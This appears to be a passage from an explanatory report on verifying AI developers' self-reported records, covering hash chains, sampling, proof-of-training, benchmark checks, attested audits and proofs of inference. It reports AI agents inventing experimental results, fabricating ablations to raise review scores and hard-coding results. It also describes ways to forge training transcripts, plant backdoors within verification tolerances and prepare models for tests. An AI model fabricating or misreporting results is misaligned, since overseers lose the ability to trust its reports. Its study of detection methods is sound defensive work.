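A company that writes its March log in June can fit it to everything it has learned since, including which days the inspectors came. A commitment made at the time of each event takes that advantage away. The usual way to make one for a growing log is a hash chain, in which each new link covers the latest entry and the link before it:

link n = hash(link n−1, entry n)

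Suppose a company deletes entry 412, which records a four-hour gas release, from a log of 1,000 entries. Every link from 412 onward changes, so if the regulator already holds link 1,000, the shortened log no longer matches it. Inserting an entry or swapping two of them has the same effect.

As with a single hash, the chain protects nothing until someone outside the company holds the latest link. If the company hands over a link once a week, it has up to a week to rewrite a new entry. A typical link is only 32 bytes long, so the company can easily send one every hour. It should send the same link to at least two recipients, such as the regulator and an outside archive, who then compare what they received. Otherwise the company could keep two chains and show them to different people.

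A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, is better when the company has secrets to protect. The company hashes the entries in pairs, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, covers the whole log. To prove that a single entry belongs to a log of 1,000, the company reveals that entry and ten hashes, and the regulator recalculates the path to the root without seeing the other 999 entries.

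A commitment fixes a record's contents, but the company can commit to a false entry as easily as to a true one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a hashed ledger for AI training, describes the same limit in its own design. The ledger makes the recorded evidence traceable and shows whether anyone has altered it, but does not verify that the training took place as recorded. A commitment does force a company that lies to choose its false entries before it knows which entries the regulator will check or what the gas buyer's meter will show.

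### How many entries to check

Checking an entry takes work. Someone has to call the technician, find the delivery note or drive to the well, so the regulator checks a random sample. If a log has N entries, k of them false, and the regulator checks n, then

chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − C(N−k, n) ÷ C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n entries out of N. This is the calculation behind the IAEA's sample sizes, turned round to give the chance of success for a chosen number of checks. With 10 false entries among 1,000, checking 100 gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. To reach 95 percent, the regulator needs about 260 checks.

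| False entries among 1,000 | Chance that 100 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 950 |
| 10 | 65 percent | 258 |
| 50 | 99.6 percent | 57 |

Sampling therefore works well against a company that falsifies its records routinely, but a random check of 100 entries out of 1,000 will miss a single false entry nine times in ten. If one false entry could hide a whole violation, such as a single large release of gas, the regulator should check every entry of that kind and sample the rest.

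As with the IAEA's samples, these figures assume that the regulator recognises every false entry it checks. Recognising only half of them would cut the 65 percent to about 40. Honest mistakes can also look like lies. If 2 percent of an honest company's entries disagree with the outside evidence because a clerk mistyped a time, a check of 100 entries will find at least one disagreement 87 percent of the time. The regulator therefore has to follow up each disagreement before calling it a lie.

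The company must not know the sample in advance. The regulator should draw it only after the company has committed to the log, using a method that neither side can influence. In the SciCheck framework, Nguyen and colleagues suggest taking the random numbers from the next block of a public ledger, which does not yet exist when the company commits. The regulator could also roll dice in front of the company's lawyer.

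### Records that someone else keeps

A sample drawn from the log cannot include an event that the company left out. To find omissions, the regulator has to start from other parties' records and look for matching entries in the log. For the gas well, the firm that rents out separators has a contract with dates, the haulier has delivery notes, and the pipeline operator has its own meter. If the delivery note says the separator arrived on 16 March and the log shows it running on 14 March, one of the two records is wrong.

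The regulator should get these records directly from the firms that issued them. If the oil company supplies the copy of the haulier's invoice, the company could have forged it, because a model can write an invoice as easily as it can write the log.

Outside firms can collude with the inspected party, and some depend on it for business, as the Gujarat auditors did. The best outside records come from someone who would lose money by confirming a false record. For example, a pipeline operator that pays for gas by volume has a financial reason to dispute deliveries it never received, whereas a consultant the company hired to certify its safety training has no such reason to dispute false training records.

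### The record of an AI training run

Some records describe work that a verifier can repeat. The most developed example is the record of an AI training run. An AI company may have to show a regulator or treaty partner that it used no more computing power than a rule allows, or that the training data contained no code for cyberattacks. Most of the evidence for either claim is a file the company wrote itself.

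A model's abilities lie in its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step the computer takes a batch of data, works out the gradient, meaning how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors, and moves all the weights slightly:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the move. From time to time the company saves all the weights in a file called a checkpoint.

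A verifier can check part of a training run by starting from one checkpoint, repeating the steps to the next with the same data, and comparing the result with the weights the company reported. The two should be very close. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training and would not give the same final weights. Computers round their numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. These differences stay small over a short stretch but grow over many steps.

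Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a formal scheme in *Proof-of-Learning*. They define a proof-of-learning as evidence that a party correctly did the computation needed to obtain a set of weights. The party that trained the model hands over its intermediate weights and a list of the data it used at each step, and the verifier repeats whichever steps it chooses. Jia and colleagues designed the scheme for ownership disputes, in which a thief claims to have trained a stolen model, and for checking work done on hired computers that might return wrong results. They counted a forgery as successful only if producing a passing record took less computation than training. They argued that working backwards from the finished weights takes at least as much computation as training does.

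A treaty needs more than that, because it must deal with an inspected party that did train the model and has the real record, but wants to present a different one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that a government might gladly spend twice the cost of training to hide a forbidden run. Shavit's version, proof of training transcript, covers the whole transcript: the settings (including the random seed), the data in order, and the checkpoints. Checking a transcript takes at most time J, and a forger who works for less than time F has at most a set probability of getting a substantially different transcript accepted. A good scheme has a small J and a very large F.

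Shavit left it to others to find a scheme that provably achieves this, but suggested ways to make forgery harder. The company could commit to its settings and data before training starts, when nobody knows what the final weights will be. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that the company has to commit to its transcript without knowing all the tests they will run.

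Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) built and tested a set of practical checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, including one that ties a training run to its data. The company hashes all the training data and uses the hash and a short random number as the seed for the starting weights and the order of the data. If the company later changes one character of one document, the required order changes completely and no longer fits the checkpoints.

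Another check uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For any document,

memorisation = average error on held-back documents − error on this document

In an honest run, this figure jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document and then slowly declines. If the jump is missing, the company probably did not use the document when it said it did. Testing 1 percent of the data was enough to see the pattern, and Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks take 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training.

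The verifier also measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints, and repeats any segment in which they moved suspiciously far. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one of 18 segments, either 50 percent more text of the same kind or 5 percent of computer code. The memorisation check detected neither, because a verifier cannot test for documents it doesn't know about. But the weights had moved further than in neighbouring segments, and repeating the segment gave a different result from the one reported.

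These checks can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, which may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. The method for fixing the order of the data also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, because the data do not exist until training is under way. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning now makes up a large part of the training of leading models.

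### Did the forgeries hold up?

Researchers showed that early proof-of-learning schemes could accept false transcripts. This seemed to mean that a company could train on forbidden data and "prove" it had used something else.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether published forgeries would fool a careful verifier. They repeated honest training steps many times, on several kinds of network trained on tables, images and text, to measure how far the results differ by rounding alone. They then measured the error that a verifier would find by repeating the forged steps. These errors were often several orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors, so a verifier who set the tolerance from measured rounding errors would have rejected the forgeries. The forgeries had passed because nobody had compared the permitted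 error with the rounding error in honest training.

That result covers forged data in the attacks known at the time. A manipulation designed to stay within the permitted error is harder to catch. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tested a trainer who nudges a model towards chosen wrong answers and keeps each nudge just small enough to pass. They compared weights by their total distance, as the 2021 scheme does. When they checked every training step of a 4-billion-parameter language model, none of the manipulations changed the model's answer. With 2,000 steps between checkpoints, all of them did, because the permitted error had grown with the number of steps.

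Su and colleagues' own method compares gradients instead of weights. It examines the full distribution of differences across the model, so that averaging does not mask a large change in a few places. No manipulation that passed this test was strong enough to change an answer, even at 2,000 steps. Testing the finished model could not have replaced this check. In one case, all ten planted errors worked, yet the manipulated image classifier scored 93.06 percent on its usual benchmark, compared with 93.14 percent for the honestly trained one.

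### Sampling the computation

The schemes of 2026 combine these tests with commitments and random sampling. In March 2026 Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, introduced AFTUNE, which checks fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They designed it for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they may not see. A regulator is in much the same position. It works in four steps:

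1. The cloud company divides the run into a grid. A model's calculations pass through a stack of layers, and one block of the grid covers, for example, four layers over eight training steps.
2. During the run, it stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer.
3. After the run, the customer picks blocks at random.
4. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot tamper with undetected, loads each chosen block, checks the hashes and repeats the calculation. The customer learns only whether the results match. The processor also signs an attestation, a statement of which software it ran.

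AFTUNE lengthened the training of an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,048 examples from 63 seconds to between 74 and 86, depending on block size. For a 14-billion-parameter model, training took 11 to 28 percent longer. Storage is a larger burden, since the 8-billion-parameter run produced 131 to 201 gigabytes of evidence, and 100,000 examples would produce about 7 terabytes at the middle setting.

The checks are slow because the protected processor is much slower than the chips that did the training. At the same middle setting, checking one block takes 48 seconds. The run has 128 blocks, so checking a tenth of them takes about ten minutes of processor time, for training that lasted 76 seconds. Several processors can share the work, and the training chips stay free for other jobs.

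Jin and colleagues use the spot-check formula given above. In their example, a cheat corrupts 100 blocks out of 1,000 and the customer checks only 10. The chance of detection is again 65 percent, because swapping the number of false items with the number of checked items doesn't change the result. How well spot checks work depends on how many blocks a fraud has to touch. A company that skips half the training to save money corrupts half the grid, and checking 5 percent of the blocks catches it 99 percent of the time. If the company instead alters 10 percent of the weights at a single moment, the damage may fit into one block, and checking half the blocks then catches it only half the time.

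A customer who knows what kind of cheating to look for can catch it more often with fewer checks. If the company poisons a tenth of the training data, checking 20 percent of all blocks at random catches it 36 percent of the time. Checking half as many blocks, all chosen from those that take in the data, catches it 98 percent of the time. Those blocks make up an eighth of the grid, so checking 10 percent of the grid covers about four-fifths of them. The customer has to keep the plan secret until the company has sent every hash, because a company that saw checks arriving during the run could guess which blocks would be checked next.

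AFTUNE can also check a model's answers, but Jin and colleagues found that the 16-bit numbers common in AI are too imprecise for this, because a harmful change can be as small as the rounding error. They recommend using at least 32-bit numbers. For training, they found that an attacker needs to make changes far larger than the rounding error, even with 16-bit numbers.

Three later schemes make different compromises. OVIG, by Su and colleagues, allows for differences between the trainer's chips and the verifier's, which matters to a regulator that cannot buy the same hardware. Across the settings they tried, honest segments failed the basic test 0.055 percent of the time on average and 1.1 percent at worst. At the worst rate, a verifier who checks 25 of the 500 segments in a million-step run would wrongly reject at least one segment in about a quarter of honest runs. Su and colleagues used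 a looser limit in their attack tests, and no honest segment failed.

OVIG also relies on a deposit, which the trainer forfeits if a check fails. The fewer segments the verifiers check, the larger the deposit has to be to make cheating unprofitable. For the example run, it is about $490 if they check 5 percent of the segments and about $2,440 if they check 1 percent. The deposit may deter a cloud company from cheating to save on electricity, but a government set on building a forbidden model would accept losing it.

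Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every update in a signed hash chain, with a short fingerprint of the weights before and after, and replay 1 percent of the updates during training. They tested this on full training runs with models of up to 2 billion parameters. It caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap as much training data as effective poisoning needs, when the changes were spread evenly over the run. By the spot-check formula, replaying 1 percent of the updates gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false update when about 300 are false. If only ten were false, the replays would miss all of them nine times in ten, although the fingerprints might still reveal some.

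That scheme is weakest at the signing step, which a disguised program performs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy or modify this program. The test-ban network keeps its signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware behind a locked door. A disguised program gives much weaker protection against a state with good engineers, though it may be enough for the research leaderboards that Liu and Sharma built it for.

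SciCheck has the verifier train a complete model of its own for comparison, which is affordable only for small models.

| Scheme | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| AFTUNE (Jin and colleagues) | 14 billion parameters | 11 to 28 percent more training time, plus 30 to 122 seconds per block checked |
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | 4 billion, with 25 million of them trained in the cost estimate | 14 percent more computing in total, with five verifiers checking 5 percent of the run |
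| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19 percent more time and 11 percent more memory, with 1 percent of updates replayed |
| SciCheck (Nguyen and colleagues) | 500,000 | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of one retraining, mostly for the verifier's own run |

The burden is small enough that a regulator could reasonably ask a company that fine-tunes models of this size for such a record. Leading models are far larger, and nobody has shown that the storage, tolerances or replays would still be manageable for them.

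### Runs that nobody declared

A perfect transcript covers only the run that the company declared. The company may have trained a second model on other chips and kept no record of it, or declared the first half of a run and continued it in secret.

Shavit proposes having the chips keep their own records. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would save a hash of the piece of the model in its memory. An inspector who later picks that chip asks the company for a transcript that leads to exactly those weights, and if the company has none, it has hidden a run. The moments have to be random because a company that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just in time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such logging is one to five years from being ready. They suggest that a data centre both sides trust could check the transcripts by re-running parts of them, so that the company's data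 never reach the other side.

Inspectors can use the same sampling logic to work out how many chips to visit. Shavit calculated in 2023 that, with 10 million chips in the world, 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. But the calculation assumes that inspectors know where every chip is and that nobody has disabled the logging. For chips sold before the logging existed, a verifier has to rely on signs of computing that the company does not write down, such as a data centre's electricity use and the traffic between its machines.

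## Establishing that a test result came from the model it describes

Regulators rely on benchmarks to learn how a finished model behaves, because even a complete record of its training and hardware does not show this. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The company that built the model often runs the benchmark itself and reports the score.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a rule lets a chatbot give harmful replies to at most 20 of 1,000 test requests, and a company reports 12. The report can be false in five ways:

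- The company never ran the test and made up the number.
- It ran the test, got 42 harmful replies and replaced 30 of them with polite refusals.
- It sent the requests to a safer model, perhaps a competitor's, and submitted that model's replies as its own.
- It tested one version of the model but serves the public another, such as a compressed copy that is cheaper to run.
- It prepared the model for the test, so that the model refuses these 1,000 requests but answers similar ones.

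Passing off another model's replies requires another model. A company can invent a score without one, but if it also has to hand over 1,000 replies, it would want a model to write them. Multiple-choice answers are easy to change by hand, but rewriting 30 long replies is tedious, and a model can do it in a minute. Swapping versions and preparing the model for the test involve no forged replies.

The best-known case of a system prepared for a test involved Volkswagen diesel cars. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had programmed them to recognise an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test. The laboratory readings were authentic, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University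 had found the discrepancy by putting instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

### Results that nobody asked an AI to invent

A test result can be false without anyone having decided to cheat. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a long task on its own, can now run tests and write up the results, and they sometimes invent results they failed to obtain. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), which describes agents for earth science, reports that after a download failed, agents generated random numbers and labeled them to look like the output of a scientific model. The developers added a program that stops any agent that does this, and it has since caught one.

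*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an agent that wrote research papers and revised them after comments from an AI reviewer. When the reviewer asked for more ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes), the agent often made some up, and its review score rose. Telling it not to invent data reliably stopped it only when it also had enough real results.

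How often this happens varies widely. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each worked on 15 research problems. Of the 135 submissions, 15 misreported the results of the existing methods they were supposed to beat, and two contained results that the agent had typed directly into the code. Three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, produced 12 of the 15 misreports but only a third of the submissions. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which about 80 percent of the inspected cases had invented or invalid results.

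Supervision helps catch invented or misrepresented results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found five cases where subordinate agents did this. The supervising agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five.

A regulator should ask for both the files that the test software wrote and the agent's account of them. If the two differ, the company may not have known about the discrepancy, so the regulator should order a new test before alleging fraud.

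### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

Reading the report is the weakest check. It can expose an arithmetic error, but a model can write a plausible account of a test that never took place.

If the regulator has the raw answers, it can rescore them. This catches a company that miscounted or has no answers to support the 12 it reported, but not one that edited the answers before handing them over. If the correct answers are public, as they are for many multiple-choice benchmarks, a forger can produce an answer sheet with any score.

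Re-running a random sample of the requests checks the reported replies against the model's behavior. If the company rewrote 30 of the 1,000 replies, 100 random re-runs would include at least one of them about 96 percent of the time, by the spot-check formula used for logs. But chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so honest replies also change from run to run. If the regulator can compare only the rates of harmful replies, 100 requests are too few. This company's true rate is 42 in 1,000. A regulator who objects to four or more harmful replies in 100 would catch it about 61 percent of the time, and would wrongly object to about 3 percent of companies whose true rate is 12 in 1,000.

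Running the whole test on requests the developer has not seen can also reveal whether it trained its model on the known ones. Suppose the model gives 12 harmful replies per 1,000 known requests and 60 per 1,000 new ones. The new requests may be harder, so the regulator should also run both sets on a few models from other companies. If those models' rates barely change, the developer probably prepared its model for the known requests. The developer's servers receive the new requests as soon as the regulator sends them, so each set is unseen for only one test.

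None of these checks shows which model answered, because the company decides what runs behind its internet address. The regulator therefore needs a hash of the exact model and evidence that the hashed model produced the answers. A signed statement from the company is not enough. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

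| Check | Invented score | Edited answers | Another model's answers | Another version in service | Model prepared for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Rarely | No | No | No | No |
| See the raw answers | If the company has none | No | Rarely | No | No |
| Re-run a sample | Usually | Often | If the company's own model answers the re-run | No | No |
| Run the whole test on unseen requests | Yes | Yes | If the company's own model answers the new test | No | Often |
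| Tie the answers to a hash of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the regulator also checks the service | No |

A hash would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because its test cars and customers' cars both carried the cheating software. A verifier who suspects that a model was prepared for the test should therefore check the hash and also test the model with requests its developer has not seen.

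### Which file the hash covers

A hash matches only an exact copy of a model, but companies often serve a modified one. To save memory, they quantize the model, which means storing each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16, for example, shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) studies this problem in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. A developer's signature on the original weights does not cover a quantized version of them. An honest outsider who repeats the quantization may get a different hash, because builds of the program round numbers differently. One compiler setting removed these differences on all the platforms tested, with negligible loss of quality, but it was still not the default in September 2026.

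With that setting, whoever quantizes the model can sign a list of everything that went into the new file, including the hash of the original weights and the settings used. Anyone who has those inputs can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. The company has to supply one input, a file of statistics that guides the rounding, because outsiders could not reproduce it exactly on the processors tested.

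A model can give different answers even when its weights are unchanged. Song lists several other ways for an operator to save money, such as shortening the hidden instructions, cutting off part of a long conversation, limiting the model's reasoning, or reusing a stored answer to a similar question. A regulator should therefore ask for a hash of the hidden instructions and settings as well as the weights.

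### An audit inside protected hardware

Companies rarely want to hand over their weights, and auditors don't want to reveal their questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose bringing the two together in a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected hardware that AFTUNE uses to check training. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
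2. A protected machine starts from a published software image and creates a new pair of keys. Its chip signs an attestation that covers the software and the public key.
3. The company and the auditor each check the attestation. The company then encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts the program and questions, so that only the protected machine can read them.
4. The machine runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the model and the test program from interfering with the rest of the system. It outputs a single overall result.
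5. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The machine publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.
6. Later, a user connects to another protected machine, which loads the company's model and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. The user checks this machine's attestation and sends a question. The answer comes back with a signed statement that links it to the model, the question and the test result.

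If the model is too large to run on the protected machine, the company can first have such a machine quantize it and sign the hashes of the original and quantized versions.

Anyone who builds this system should check that the signature in step 5 covers the result. The text of *Attestable Audits* says it does, but in its pseudocode the chip signs only the hashes, and the machine publishes the result separately. Someone who controlled the connection to the log could then change the result without invalidating the signature.

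Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, quantized to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news articles to summarize) and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies). The protected machine had no graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs AI models, and produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 for an unprotected GPU running the 16-bit version.

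The price table in *Attestable Audits* lists 100,000 tokens at $5.80 on the protected machine, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. The protected machine therefore costs 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, as the paper states, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the GPU figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU. A small test on the protected machine would still be affordable. Writing 500 summaries of about 38 tokens each costs roughly a dollar, but takes nearly three hours.

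Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with similar protection to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold. But in 2025 the protection could not cover several GPUs at once, as larger models need, so a company with such a model would still have to audit a smaller version of it.

They suggest that the company could then serve the full model and present the audit of the quantized one as a valid approximation. But in their own tests, the quantized model answered 51.4 percent of the MMLU questions correctly on the protected machine, while the 16-bit version scored 58.9 percent on the GPU, partly because it could process longer texts. Toxic replies were about equally common, at 12 and 13 in 500. The attestation shows that the quantized model came from the full one, but a regulator who needs to know how the full model behaves still has to test it.

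### When the inspected party owns the machine

Attestation depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that in 2025 researchers with physical access to servers broke the attestation of protected hardware from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, so Intel does not claim its chips withstand them. AMD took the same position.

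That position may suit a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, which has little reason to open its servers to spy on a customer. In a compliance check, the machine's owner may be the party under suspicion. The owner can spend months tampering with the server in private, and may be able to hide a violation if it succeeds. An attestation from such a machine is good evidence against cheating by software alone, but not against a skilled owner willing to tamper with the hardware.

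Schnabl and colleagues claim that their design resists physical attackers because the hardware encrypts its memory. The research published later in 2025 undermines that claim. AFTUNE has the same weakness, since Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the protected hardware from their analysis.

Moving the machine to the auditor's building would keep the company away from it, but the auditor might then open it and copy the weights. A neutral site would suit both sides better, with seals and cameras that each can check, as at a nuclear plant. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that users can choose which attestation to trust. But a single compromised machine could then leak both the model and the questions.

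### Proof without trusted hardware

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust a chip. The company publishes a commitment to its weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produce that answer to the question asked. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

A short proof can cover billions of calculations because random checks expose errors very efficiently. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the company claims that

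(1 2 / 3 4) × (5 6 / 7 8) = (19 22 / 43 51)

where a slash starts a new row. The last number should be 50. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 10, and multiplies both sides by them. The left side comes to 277 and 629, the right side to 277 and 639, so the claim is false. The error would have gone unnoticed only if the verifier had picked 0 instead of 10. If it chooses from two billion numbers, the chance of that is one in two billion. For large matrices, this takes far less work than the multiplication itself.

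Modern proof systems apply the same principle to committed numbers that the verifier never sees. They derive the random numbers from a hash of what the company has already committed to, so the company cannot choose convenient ones.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that produces proofs of which model generated an output, and suggested that these proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. This is the largest model used with such proofs so far, with 400 billion parameters, though it uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token. One H100, a GPU made for data centres, proved about 110 tokens a second.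 This took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing, but earlier systems were far slower. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that one of them, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds on average.

The proof covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the token it scores highest. Ordinary services use rounded decimals and often choose at random, so their replies differ. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary version matched the whole-number version's choices at every token. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, cites a comparison in which the two versions chose different tokens at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4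 percent in another. Even at 6.8 percent, if the differences were independent, fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout, so Ticong's result is not surprising. A company that wants to prove its test results this way therefore has to serve the whole-number version to the public too, or the proof will cover a version the public doesn't use.

FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and by default checks only one token per request. One token may be enough for a multiple-choice test, because the answer is a single letter. Proving 1,000 questions of maximum length would take one GPU about 2.6 hours. The regulator would receive about 19 gigabytes of proofs and need under five hours to check them. But if a model reasons at length before answering, its output would exceed the 1,024-token limit.

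Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including any random choices and the decision to stop. For Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, it proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. At that price, 1,000 test answers of this length would cost $64. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so it is best suited to models whose weights are already public.

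Converting the model to whole numbers also changes its behaviour. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same token as the original at 86 percent of positions. Its versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 2 points of the originals on MMLU and a set of school maths problems.

Song's FlashProve-Next avoids the conversion by proving random samples of the calculation that the ordinary service performed. By default, however, a provider can pass after skipping just under half of the calculation or replacing just under half of the tokens. Song designed the method to protect customers from being sold a cheaper model, and explicitly does not aim to catch small edits to the output. This makes it a poor choice for test results, because changing one letter at the end of a long answer can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Lowering both limits to 10 percent takes about 6.6 times as many samples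 and would still let that edit through.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a proof that takes much less computation and reveals only the values along one path through the network. The verifier can check it in 12 milliseconds, but it covers only a small part of the calculation. The researchers compared it with zkLLM, an older system that proves the whole calculation.

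| System | Model | Proving cost | Proof size | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per run of the model | 0.2 MB | The whole calculation |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 72 to 94 times ordinary GPU time | 19 MB | One token per request by default, whole-number version |
| Sable (Solberg) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 41 to 50 times ordinary GPU time | 141 MB | The whole reply, whole-number version |
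| FlashProve-Next (Song) | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds per proof | 8 MB | Random samples of the ordinary calculation |

### Repeating the answers with room for rounding

If the regulator can obtain the weights, or work with them on the company's premises, it can run the model again. The results will not match exactly, because rounding depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests the chip is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice turned off and produced 80 different outputs.

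Their method, Token-DiFR, makes use of how most software picks the next token:

score = logit + temperature × noise

The model computes a number called a logit for each possible token, with higher logits for likelier tokens. The software adds noise to each logit, scaled by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest resulting score. The noise looks random, but a starting number called the seed determines it completely. A verifier who knows the seed can compute the same scores and see which token the software should have picked.

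Suppose that at one point in an answer, "no" scores 2.45, "yes" 2.40 and "perhaps" 0.40. The gap between the top score and the score of the word in the company's answer is 0 for "no", 0.05 for "yes" and 2.05 for "perhaps". Rounding could explain a gap of 0.05, but 2.05 is far too large. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from machines it trusts.

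In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, a random sample from a 4-bit model looked worse than a random honest sample more than 99.9 percent of the time. Smaller changes were harder to detect: for a 30-billion-parameter model running on several types of chip, the method had trouble distinguishing a temperature of 1.1 from the stated 1.0. The check takes fairly little compute, because a model can often process existing text three to five times as fast as it can write it.

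The average gap works well for detecting a provider that uses the wrong model throughout, but it may hide a single edited letter, so the verifier should also look at the largest gaps. The regulator should choose the seed, and only after the company has committed to the model. Otherwise the company could run the test with many seeds and submit the most favorable result.

Other methods compare the model's internal numbers. Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. *VeriLLM* (2025) reports that an Apple processor and an Nvidia GPU gave slightly different internal numbers for the same 7-billion-parameter model, but quantizing the model changed them much more. *IMMACULATE* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the model's output scores, measuring how far they are from those of an ideal full-precision run.

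Comparing internal numbers is not enough to protect a test result. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a cheat can write any text, run the real model over it and submit the internal numbers from that run. The company that turned 30 harmful replies into refusals could pass the comparison this way, but Token-DiFR would probably detect the change, because the model would not have generated those refusals.

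### Checking the model the public gets

After approving a model, the regulator must still check whether the public gets the model it tested. It can buy access like any other customer and compare the service's replies with those of a trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues describe two such tests. One, by Gao and others, gives the service and the copy the same prompts and calculates whether their replies differ more than chance would explain. It needs no access to the weights, so a regulator could use replies saved during the audit as its reference.

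The other test, by Zhu and others, ranks one reply from the service alongside about 100 from a trusted copy by how likely the copy was to produce each one. If the service runs the same model, its replies should be equally likely to land at any rank, so replies that rank among the ten least likely much more than a tenth of the time show that the service differs from the copy.

The change may be an honest mistake. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version in how they used software tools. They also cite a bug that degraded Anthropic's service for weeks before the company noticed. A regulator that finds a mismatch should therefore ask the operator to explain it before concluding that the operator swapped the model on purpose.

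Buying access to the model is the closest equivalent to driving the Volkswagens on ordinary roads. It works only if the operator cannot tell which requests come from the regulator, so the regulator should use accounts that do not carry its name. Its questions should also resemble those of real customers, because the model may otherwise detect the test from the wording, as the cars' software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel.

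## Measuring AI computing without relying on the operator's records

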